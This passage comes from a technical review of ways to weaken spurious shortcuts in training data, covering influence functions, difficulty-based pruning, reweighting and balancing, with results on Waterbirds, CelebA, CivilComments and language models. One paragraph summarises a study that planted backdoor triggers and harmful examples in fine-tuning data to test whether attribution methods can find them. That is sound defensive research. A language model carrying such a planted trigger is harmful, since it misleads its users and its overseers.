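The small adapter and the 1% sample produced a weak assistant. It gave usable, in-role replies 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published fine-tuned model. Full fine-tuning on all the data might give different results. With only 100 questions per behaviour, the experiment could also have missed modest effects.

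One commenter on the post also called its title misleading, and the reply conceded that the work is not relevant to pretraining data. Another noted that much of OLMo's mid-training data already resembles its fine-tuning data, which is why Rosser and Lee had repeated key tests on the earlier model.

A third commenter questioned a test in which Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training documents and found that the share of answers containing bold text did not fall. In a quick replication with an AI model's help, the commenter found that the share did fall when bold was removed from the right documents. The replication also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, rather than 29%. If the 69% figure is right, fine-tuning added much less of this behaviour than the original test suggested, and deletion had less to undo. The commenter warned that the replication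 might be wrong in subtle ways.

### Influence against simpler signals

Other comparisons have no consistent winner. Yu and colleagues list benchmarks on which keyword search beats gradient-based attribution and others on which it loses. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on selecting training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and in some uses a simple alternative such as a language-model classifier did as well or better. *Influcoder* (2026) cites the same benchmark as evidence that influence methods consistently beat baselines on the last two tasks, so the conclusion seems to depend on which baselines are included.

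One of the toxicity tests resembles the shortcut problem. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The attribution methods did much worse in a version where the ordinary data also included safe refusals of toxic requests. These refusals are like bias-conflicting examples because they share the topic and wording of the unsafe examples but have the opposite kind of answer.

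A planted backdoor is even closer to a shortcut, since a trigger in the prompt predicts the response. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted harmful examples and backdoors in the fine-tuning data of three language models. On Llama-3-8B, LESS found harmful examples fairly well, with 45% of its top 100 correct, but only 5% were correct for backdoors. The backdoor figure stayed near 5% from the top 10 to the top 250, as it would if the examples were in random order. The classical influence function scored 23% for harmful examples and 3% for backdoors.

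The paper's own method scored 100% on both. It represents each example by the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient showing how those activations should change to produce the first word of the response. It then ranks training examples by how closely they match the bad test case. This suits a planted trigger, which affects the prompt and the response in much the same way every time, whereas natural shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, vary more.

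How researchers combine influence scores can matter as much as how they calculate them. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compares four ways of turning TracIn scores into a ranking of suspicious examples. Self-influence was best at finding random label errors, though it did worse when errors were rare. Summing each example's influence over a validation set worked worst, because helpful and harmful effects cancelled out.

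Myrtakis and colleagues also added images from one data set to another, such as pictures of clothing to CIFAR-10, and gave them one of the existing class labels. The network learned to classify these images perfectly, but none of the four rankings could separate them from the rest. This shows that a pattern can be hard to find from influence scores even when the network has fully learned it.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025) argue in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that better implementation could improve the poor results of influence functions on language models. They added noise to eight language data sets, deleted the 30% of examples rated most harmful, and retrained, with ten seeds for each setting. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than those from the first layers. Combining the layers by rank or by voting often worked better than the usual averaging.

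However, their rank and voting methods ignore every validation example that the model gets wrong. When a model relies on a shortcut, those are mostly the bias-conflicting examples that a query set needs. Anyone using these methods against a shortcut would have to drop that rule.

Influence rankings also tend to pick examples that are alike. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that when standard influence methods chose training data for small models, their selections came mostly from a few classes and performed worse than random selection. Accounting for interactions between examples made the selection about as diverse as a random one. Picking similar examples matters less when the goal is to delete a shortcut that thousands of similar images share, but deleting mostly from one class would unbalance the data.

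The best signal for finding harmful examples can differ from the best one for finding helpful examples. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that influence was better than gradient similarity at identifying harmful summary pairs, but gradient similarity was better at identifying helpful ones. Deleting the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the 30% that influence rated most helpful left accuracy at about 56%.

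### Rewriting the chosen examples

The September 2026 study by Luo and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of influence and difficulty. They selected equal numbers of fine-tuning examples by EK-FAC influence, TRAK, several simpler gradient scores, a probe, loss or chance. They then rewrote the answers and retrained OLMo2-1B. Selecting by influence produced the largest and most lasting change in how often the model declined unanswerable questions. When the new answers discouraged declining, the probe had a stronger effect early in training, but its advantage faded. When the new answers encouraged declining, most of the other methods, including loss, had effects much closer to those of random selection.

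This is evidence that selecting samples by influence can work better than selecting them by a difficulty score on the same data. But the experiment rewrote the selected samples instead of deleting them, and it did not target a shortcut.

The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that four models declined to answer after Luo and colleagues rewrote 2.5% of the training answers to encourage this.

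| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Examples rated harmful rewritten | Examples rated helpful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 63.3 | 59.7 |

Choosing examples by influence beat choosing them at random on every model, though on Gemma3-4B choosing the examples rated harmful gained only two points more than choosing at random. The models also declined more questions they could have answered. In a related test on refusing dangerous requests, the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.368 or 0.252, depending on which end of the ranking was rewritten.

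Rewriting a training example has a stronger effect than deleting it because rewriting replaces the example's training signal with an opposing one instead of only removing it. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence of the rewritten examples, the scores of those first rated harmful had changed sign.

Applying this to Waterbirds would require changing the image, because a waterbird on water already has the right label. Deleting 120 aligned images, 2.5% of the training set, would lower the shortcut's log-odds weight from 2.94 to 2.92. Pasting the birds from those images onto the opposite background instead would lower it to 2.51, because each change removes an aligned example and adds a conflicting one.

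The two language-model studies seem to disagree about refusal. Rosser and Lee reduced it by deleting training examples, but Luo and colleagues could not reliably change it that way. One likely reason is that Rosser and Lee deleted more examples, 10% or 25% compared with 2.5%. Another likely reason is the choice of examples, since the probe and the judge worked best for Rosser and Lee, while Luo and colleagues used influence.

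### What each method needs

Every method ends with retraining, which took more time and money than scoring in Rosser and Lee's experiment. Scoring with EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs. Most of that time went into estimating the curvature, which does not depend on the behaviour, so the same estimate can be reused for every behaviour. The judge cost more in total than EK-FAC, and the probe cost much less. To speed up influence scoring, *Influcoder* trains a small model to reproduce an influence ranking, and it processes examples 18 times faster than the fastest comparable substitute.

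| Method | Labels or description | Query examples | Gradient of each training example | Training before the final retraining | Main computing cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL2N | None, but some idea of the shortcut's strength | None | No | Several networks, part of the way | Predictions for every example |
| AFLite | None | None | No | One model, on a tenth of the data | 64 linear classifiers per round |
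| Self-influence, early in training | None | None | Yes, for the last layer | Three networks, five passes each | Last-layer gradients and curvature |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Shortcut labels for the queries | Yes, preferably bias-conflicting | Yes | One model | About 16 processor-hours for 25,000 documents and 7 billion parameters |
| D3M | Group labels for the validation set | The validation set | Yes | 100 networks | Gradients from all 100 networks |
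| Probe | A description of the behaviour | Synthetic answers with and without it | No | None | One pass over each document |
| Language-model judge | A written scoring guide | None | No | None | One reading of each document per behaviour |

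## What does deletion cost in lost data and uneven results?

Balancing a data set by deletion can remove most of the examples. If n examples are split equally between two classes, and a two-valued shortcut agrees with the label in a share r of each class, the bias-conflicting examples form two groups of n(1 − r)/2. Cutting the two aligned groups to the same size leaves 2(1 − r) of the data. Out of 10,000 examples, 4,000 remain at 80% alignment, 1,000 at 95% and 200 at 99%.

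Stopping earlier removes less data. Deleting aligned examples to lower the alignment from r to a target s keeps (1 − r)/(1 − s) of the data. Going from 95% to 75% keeps a fifth of the examples, but under the log-odds account the shortcut's weight falls only from 2.9 to 1.1.

Balancing cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so it removes more data when the classes are unequal. Balancing Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of its 4,795 images, which is under 5% rather than the 10% the formula gives. Additional shortcuts reduce the data further. If k independent shortcuts each agree with the label in a share r of examples, balancing keeps [2(1 − r)]ᵏ of the data. UrbanCars-A, a set of 8,000 car pictures, has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car, and each agrees with the label in 95% of pictures. Balancing its eight groups would leave 80 pictures.

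Models often still do well on the standard benchmarks despite this loss. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports a worst-group error of 15.1% for a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA. The error was 25.6% for a network too small to fit all the data, trained on the full set with extra weight on the small groups. Their average errors were almost equal. When Dharmasiri and colleagues used true group labels to pick Waterbirds images, a 5% subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, and a 60% subset gave 77.6%. Both subsets had the same 56 images of waterbirds on land, but the larger one had many more images in which the background matched the bird. Average accuracy was 92.2% with the smaller subset and 98.0% with the larger.

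These results may make deletion look better than it is. Dharmasiri and colleagues' image models were pretrained on ImageNet, so they did not have to learn what a bird looks like from 240 pictures. Idrissi and colleagues also suspect that the usual benchmarks are too easy, since models can solve them with so little data. AFLite's image networks, which were trained from scratch, did much worse on filtered data than on the full set.

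### One rule on ten data sets

Balancing requires group labels. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested what happens without them on ten data sets with known shortcuts, scoring the training examples in five ways. Three scores come from a model trained on the data: the uncertainty of the model's prediction, the number of times the model learns and then forgets an example, and EL2N. The other two measure the distance from an example's embedding to the nearest cluster (SelfSup) or to the centre of its class.

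For each score, they kept the hardest examples, the easiest, those nearest the median, or a sample from every level of difficulty. A fifth rule kept examples at random, and a control used the true labels to make the groups as equal as possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when 40% of the data remained, so keeping the hardest examples meant deleting the easiest 60%.

| Data set (shortcut) | Random 40% | Hardest 40% by EL2N | Easiest 40% by EL2N | Groups as equal as possible |
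|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (colour) | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 64.0 |
| UrbanCars-A | 16.8 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 50.4 |
| MetaShift (indoors or outdoors) | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| UrbanCars-C (object) | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.6 |
| NICO (setting, such as grass or water) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| CivilComments (mention of a social group) | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
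| MultiNLI (negation words) | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| CelebA (gender) | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Deleting the easiest examples beat random deletion on six data sets, tied on one and lost by 14 to 21 points on the other three. Both text data sets were among those three. One of them, CivilComments, contains online comments to classify as toxic or neutral, and the toxic comments more often mention a group such as women or Muslims.

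On CelebA, the opposite rule, deleting the hardest examples, did best. One possible reason is that gender is a weak shortcut for hair colour. Delzer and Bender call it the most complex shortcut in their study. They also note that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. The hardest images may therefore be mostly faces with doubtful hair labels.

Chance probably explains part of the CelebA gap too. Training on a random 10% of the images gave 75.6%, a random 40% gave 58.9% and a random 60% gave 73.3%. Four times as much data should not make a model 17 points worse. Dharmasiri and colleagues report no spread over seeds for these results, so single cells in the table deserve little trust, and the pattern across data sets is more informative.

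Pruning with embedding-based scores was less likely to remove bias-conflicting examples by accident, because on realistic data the scores barely distinguished those examples from bias-aligned ones. For the same reason, the scores are poorly suited to countering a shortcut. No selection rule based on SelfSup stood out across the ten data sets.

### Why a less biased subset can train a worse model

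Dharmasiri and colleagues measured the bias level of each subset by dividing a shortcut value's frequency within a class by its overall frequency, then taking the largest such ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association. In Waterbirds, water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds but in only 26% of all images, which gives a ratio of 3.67.

The bias level can fall even when the background matches the bird about as often as before. It is only 1.87 in a random tenth of Waterbirds with equal numbers of each class, because deleting landbirds made water backgrounds more common overall, and that alone lowered the ratio.

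The larger problem is that any measure based on group sizes leaves out what a model learns from the examples. To test this, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C with identical numbers from each group. Within each group, they picked images at random, took the hardest, or took the easiest. The hardest images gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than random ones, even though the bias level was the same.

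In very small subsets, this effect can outweigh everything else. When only the hardest 10% of CivilComments remained, worst-group accuracy was 5.0% and average accuracy was 10.0%. Guessing would score 50% on a two-class task, so the model had learned nearly the reverse of the correct rule. On MultiNLI, where guessing scores 33%, average accuracy was 19.5%. The hardest examples in these datasets probably include many wrong labels and odd cases where the usual evidence points to the wrong answer.

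Keeping only the easiest examples causes a failure that is harder to notice, because average accuracy can remain high. Training on the easiest 5% of Waterbirds gave an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 24.8%.

Dharmasiri and colleagues found that excluding the hardest 3% of examples often fixed the worst failures, even though it raised the bias level. Selecting examples of medium difficulty also helped in the smallest subsets, but with 10% of Waterbirds it gave 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for selecting the hardest examples.

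Redundancy is another reason ranked deletion fails at small data set sizes. Suppose a data set contains 50 nearly identical photographs of a gull over the sea. Each is easy to learn because the other 49 contain nearly the same information, so a ranking calculated once puts all 50 near the bottom. Deleting 45 does little harm, but deleting the last five removes everything the model could have learned about gulls over the sea. Random deletion would probably have left a few.

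*Data Pruning* found this pattern with EL2N and forgetting scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial data set. Deleting about 40% of CIFAR-10 caused almost no loss of accuracy, but deleting by score was only about two points better than deleting at random. When very little data remained, random subsets did better than the examples rated most important. Reversing the ranking also helped when so little data was left, so an example's value depends on which others are still present. Recalculating the scores during deletion, as AFLite does, should reduce the problem.

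In the same study, when 30% of the training examples were given wrong labels, deleting the easiest examples first made accuracy collapse because the mislabeled examples were deleted last. None of these tests involved a shortcut.

### The choice of cut-off

The same ranking can help or harm depending on how many samples are deleted. The next table shows the worst-group accuracy from training on the hardest examples by EL2N minus that from training on a random subset, using figures from Dharmasiri and colleagues. A positive number means that deleting the easiest examples worked better than deleting at random.

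| Data set | 60% kept | 40% kept | 10% kept | 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +5.9 | +16.4 | +28.0 | −12.8 |
| Coloured digits | −15.8 | +25.2 | +63.1 | +88.6 |
| MetaShift | −4.6 | +4.7 | −47.1 | −49.2 |
| MultiNLI | +7.3 | −14.5 | −50.7 | −29.3 |
| CivilComments | −17.0 | −14.4 | −72.9 | −59.4 |
| CelebA | −12.2 | −20.6 | −33.9 | −7.2 |

Four of the six rows change sign. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping the hardest examples as long as the subset is large enough to perform as well as a random one of the same size. They put the threshold at about 10% for Waterbirds and 40% for MetaShift and CivilComments. Their results don't support the CivilComments threshold, since training on the hardest 60% of that dataset still did 17 points worse than training on a random 60%.

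Results also differ between laboratories. Using the hardest tenth of Waterbirds by EL2N, Dharmasiri and colleagues got 68.5% and Fazla and Hashemi got 88.1%, though the lead over a random tenth was similar, at 28 and 26 points. On UrbanCars-B, the hardest tenth did 12 points better than a random tenth in one study and 23 points worse in the other.

### Seeds, single runs and tuning

Results can also vary between runs of the same method. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 64.9 ± 1.5 for ordinary training and 73.1 ± 7.1 for CVaR DRO, which focuses on the examples with the highest loss. A single run of CVaR DRO could double the apparent gain or erase it. The study left out some baselines because they were consistently poor or unstable even after careful tuning.

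Influence pruning has the same problem, and its scores also vary randomly. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) pruned a collection of worked mathematics solutions. They first identified one set of questions that Llama-3-8B got right only after fine-tuning on the collection, and a second set that it got right only before. They then deleted the 10% of training examples that did little for the first set and pushed the model towards wrong answers on the second, and fine-tuned again.

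Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 81.1% after targeted deletion, compared with 78.4% after random deletion and 77.2% with no deletion. But deleting a random tenth of the training samples raised scores on all five tests in the study. Random deletion doesn't target bad examples, so either chance or the smaller amount of fine-tuning can shift these scores, and with only one training run per setting, there is no way to tell which. On Qwen2.5-Math, a model from another family, training on all the data scored best on two of the five tests and random deletion on a third.

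Tuning adds a less visible source of error. Most of the data sets in Delzer and Bender's study had 200 validation images, with only two in each minority group. A model that is right on half of such images gets both right a quarter of the time, so someone who tries 20 settings of that quality can expect about five to look perfect on that group. In one of their tests on blond hair, the setting that scored best in validation clearly did not score best on the test set.

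### Do large language models need filtering at all?

A more basic objection from research on pretraining is that a large enough model may gain more from extra data than it loses from bad data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, and trained models of different sizes on each, sometimes for many passes.

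At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with those trained on most of the filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered text did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions, once training had gone on long enough. Larger models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

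This approach takes a great deal of computation. With a billion parameters, the model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text, and about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would outperform text from one standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs.

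Filtering still helps below that level. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens and found that filtered text gave better results on eight tasks than randomly chosen text. Other text replaced what the filter rejected, so the training set stayed the same size. Pruning Waterbirds does shrink the training set, because there is no spare data to replace the deleted samples.

An alternative to deletion is to label text by quality and keep it. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained on text with quality labels performed better when the training data included the lower-quality tiers, and the advantage grew with the amount of computation.

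These findings provide little direct evidence about shortcuts. Mohri and colleagues mostly measured average loss on ordinary text, and a shortcut can lower average loss while making results much worse for a small group. Their explanation also requires the model to distinguish bad data from good. In their mathematical model, the two kinds of data have completely separate inputs, so a large enough network can handle them with separate components. But pictures of a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land both show the bird, and nothing marks the first picture as misleading.

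Mohri and colleagues expect unusual inputs to do models little harm, but they expect wrong answers to hurt them, such as many documents that name Copenhagen as the capital of France. Shortcut examples fit neither case well. Every label in Waterbirds is right for the whole picture, so by this reasoning a large model should be able to handle the dataset. But if a network uses only the background, the right answer for a given background changes between the training set and a balanced test set. The study therefore gives much more reason to doubt broad quality filters than to doubt deletion aimed at a known shortcut.

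A broad filter can make a shortcut stronger. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters those reports describe for removing harmful text. The filters removed harmful documents, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more underrepresented. In a task like CivilComments, harmless comments that mention those groups are the bias-conflicting examples, so a filter that removes them would strengthen the correlation between mentions of those groups and toxicity.

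### Giving examples more weight instead of deleting others

An alternative to deletion that loses no data is to keep every example and change how much each one counts. Balanced sampling does this by drawing from every group equally often. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.

GroupDRO adjusts the group weights during training. After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, then with η = 0.1 the higher-loss group's weight is 0.525 after one step and 0.88 after 20.

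Both methods have little effect once a large network has memorised the 56 images, because every group's loss is then near zero, whatever its weight. Idrissi and colleagues add that when only the outermost examples determine a classifier's boundary, as in the geometric account from the first section, reweighting the examples does not move the boundary, but deleting some of the outermost ones does. Reweighting therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, or early stopping.

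The evidence supports this account. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting methods sometimes got worse over long training, while balancing by deletion was more stable. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* found that making the network larger increased worst-group error with reweighting and decreased it with deletion. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that GroupDRO is very sensitive to the starting weights and to noisy minority examples early in training. Its method delays reweighting until the classifier has settled.

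GroupDRO needs group labels for the whole training set, but Just Train Twice (JTT) trains without them. JTT trains one model, treats the examples that model misclassifies as probably bias-conflicting, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. The first round has to end before the model memorises the bias-conflicting examples, and researchers usually decide when to stop using validation data with group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* therefore counts JTT among the methods that need group labels for validation.

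JTT also gives extra weight to mislabeled examples, since the first model misclassifies those too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses this with KNN-RAD, a method that uses similar examples to correct doubtful labels before rebalancing.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a way to avoid choosing a stopping point. It relies on memorised answers breaking more easily than answers that follow a shared rule, and it works as follows:

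1. Train a model on Waterbirds in the ordinary way until it fits the data.
2. Blur every training image enough to destroy fine detail but not the overall layout and colour.
3. Record whether the blur changes the predicted class.
4. Split each class into images whose prediction changed and images whose prediction did not.
5. Train again from the original starting weights, drawing equally often from the four resulting groups.

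The blur changed the prediction for about 70% of bias-conflicting images, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while using true group labels gave 85.8%.

This is a large gain for such a rough detector, since only 169 of the 462 images it flagged were bias-conflicting. By Kumar's counts, the new sampling would lower the share of aligned images the model sees from 95% to about 78%, well short of balance. Balancing the same four groups by deletion would have left only about 300 images. But the study used one data set, one seed and one amount of blur, and it did not compare the method with JTT or with deletion under the same conditions.

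### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also keeps the data. It trains a model on the full dataset, then retrains only the last layer on a small group-balanced set, so deletion affects only a few thousand parameters. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the core feature and that the problem is the last layer giving the shortcut too much weight.

The result depends heavily on those earlier layers. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied several methods to the last layer of networks trained in a deliberately simple way. GroupDRO reached worst-group accuracies of 65.4% and 75.7% on two benchmarks, compared with published figures of 91.4% and 88.9%. The published versions did not use these fixed features, so the figures are not directly comparable. The study also excluded 33 of its 200 runs because their worst-group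 accuracy fell below a set minimum.

Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining and GroupDRO under much harsher conditions than the usual benchmarks. Most of their data sets had 800 training images, and in the versions shown here, except Follicles, the shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time. By the formula, balancing keeps 4% of such data. This matches DFR's balanced set, which had only 32 images, eight from each group.

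They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds images instead of removing them. CFKD uses an image generator to change a training image just enough to alter the model's answer. If a teacher sees that only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the new image to the training set with its original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. DFR and GroupDRO used true group labels.

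| Task (shortcut) | No correction | DFR | GroupDRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling or not (strength of a watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Blond or not (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue slides (colour tint from the hospital) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Follicles: maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

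DFR did little for the squares and the blond faces because the model already classified all 32 images correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. It did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the model still misclassified about 18% of them. Using images the model had not seen would probably have helped, but the smallest group had only eight examples, too few to hold any out of training.

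GroupDRO kept all 800 images but still had the same eight examples in each minority group. Keeping all the data avoids one drawback of deletion, but it doesn't add the missing bias-conflicting examples. CFKD creates such examples, which probably explains its lead, but it did not help in every case. In a second version of the tissue task, with the shortcut skewed in only one class, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while GroupDRO raised it to 75.6%.

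The comparison also favours CFKD because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on unbiased data and so provided information that the other methods lacked. GroupDRO started from a model that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers normally use it from the beginning of training.

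## Why can a shortcut remain after the examples behind it are gone?

The simplest reason is that the deletion was incomplete. By the log-odds account, a cue keeps some weight as long as it agrees with the label in more than half of the remaining examples. A shortcut can also persist after most of its correlation with the label is gone. The remaining data may contain cues that overlap with it, a second shortcut, or examples that indirectly support the same rule. The model may also have learned the shortcut before it saw the filtered data.

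### Overlapping cues

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to weaken thousands of correlations between words and labels at once. Besides SNLI and MNLI, they used QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Some correlations were extreme. In SNLI, "nobody" appeared in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs.

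The study kept every training example and weighted the examples so that each word would be spread as evenly as possible over the labels. In SNLI, this covered 3,866 words. One of them, "nobody", appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 examples with other labels. To balance that word alone, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction. Balancing it by deletion would leave at most six of the contradictions.

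The table shows how far, on average, a label's share among examples containing a given word, or pair of neighbouring words, differs from its share among all examples. Zero would mean no correlation between the label and the word or pair.

| Data set | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
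| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Reweighting reduced the correlations for single words but increased them for word pairs. On MNLI, even the single-word gap grew, from 0.022 to 0.084, so Serrano and colleagues didn't train any models on the reweighted MNLI.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the other three data sets, with three seeds each. For the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, they compared accuracy on test examples with the word's usual label to accuracy on those with another label. They also calculated how likely a gap that large would be if the model's errors fell at random.

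On SNLI, that probability rose from at most 2 × 10⁻²³ with ordinary training to about 10⁻¹⁴ after reweighting. On QQP, it rose from at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to at most 10⁻⁵. The evidence of bias on both data sets was weaker after reweighting but still very strong. On QNLI, the probabilities after reweighting were between 0.26 and 0.76, so there was no clear sign of bias.

These probabilities measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. An accuracy gap can also arise because examples with unusual labels are harder or mislabelled. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite" in SNLI. A photo caption rarely reveals anyone's favorite thing, so a hypothesis with that word is normally neutral, and the few exceptions may be poor examples. Memorisation, a familiar weakness of reweighting, may also contribute.

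The growth in word-pair correlations suggests another explanation. If "nobody is" still predicts contradiction, a model can learn much the same shortcut from that pair as from "nobody" alone. But the study measured these correlations only in the data and did not test whether the trained models used word pairs.

### The limits of balancing

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, such as after "not" or in sarcasm, so a reader needs the context.

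They model how such correlations arise when people write or choose examples. Suppose reviews containing "amazing" would be positive as often as negative, but the person collecting the data discards a share r of the negative ones and draws again. The share of reviews with the word that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), or two-thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the correlation easier to detect.

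*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) extends the argument to combinations of words. Consider a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it would then misjudge "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good". Balancing the word pairs as well would prevent this, but the training set would then contain no information about sentiment.

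Filtering would therefore have to remove enough examples to eliminate the shortcuts while keeping enough information for a model to learn the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any amount of filtering does both. They also say that some correlations are worth learning, because people rely on sensible defaults when a text leaves things out, such as the assumption that someone who receives a gift is happy, which is usually but not always true.

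They also point out that stronger models can do well on data sets that were filtered to be hard for earlier ones. Early models scored 47% on HellaSWAG, a common-sense test whose makers had filtered out easy questions, and later ones reached 93%. We can't tell from the higher score alone whether the later models found subtler shortcuts or became better at the task.

Under this argument, removing every correlation is impossible, but weakening a particular one may still be possible, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can improve generalisation. Gardner and colleagues found supporting evidence in SNLI when they compared its "ambiguous" examples, those on which a model's confidence varied most during training, with a random subset of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer detectable correlations between words and labels.

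Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can correlate with a label without being a shortcut. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" normally leaves the sentiment the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In a simple grammar of such sentences, every word is uncorrelated with sentiment only if negation appears in exactly half of the positive sentences and exactly half of the negative ones. Real text would very rarely be balanced this way, so Eisenstein concludes that choosing which correlations to remove requires knowledge of the task.

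Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested this distinction on MNLI using two cues. One was a planted "!!" that appeared mostly with neutral pairs but was irrelevant to the label. The other was word overlap, which often matters to the label but does not decide it alone. For example, if the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor", changing "doctor" to "guard" in a hypothesis that follows from it changes the label.

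Researchers balanced each cue by deleting training examples, trained RoBERTa-large, and measured how easily a simple classifier could read the cue from the model's internal representation. The ease score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. The word-overlap result does not show that the model still misused the cue, because a model that understands the sentences also needs to represent which words they share.

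A test can also exaggerate how much of a shortcut remains. On high-overlap pairs that were not entailed, the same kind of model scored 56.2% on HANS but 93.6% on MNLI's evaluation data. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so Joshi and colleagues warn that a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. Deleting high-overlap entailments would not teach a model those constructions.

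Losing data can also hide the benefit of balancing. *When More is Less* (2023) studied models trained on data from two hospitals. Such models can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting a disease that is more common at one of them. Making the disease equally common in both hospitals' data often improved worst-group performance, and the benefit was more consistent when the training set stayed the same size.

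### A second shortcut can take over

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset built to test what happens when data contain two shortcuts. Each picture shows a city or country car pasted onto a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In UrbanCars-A, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, and both mismatch it in only 0.25%.

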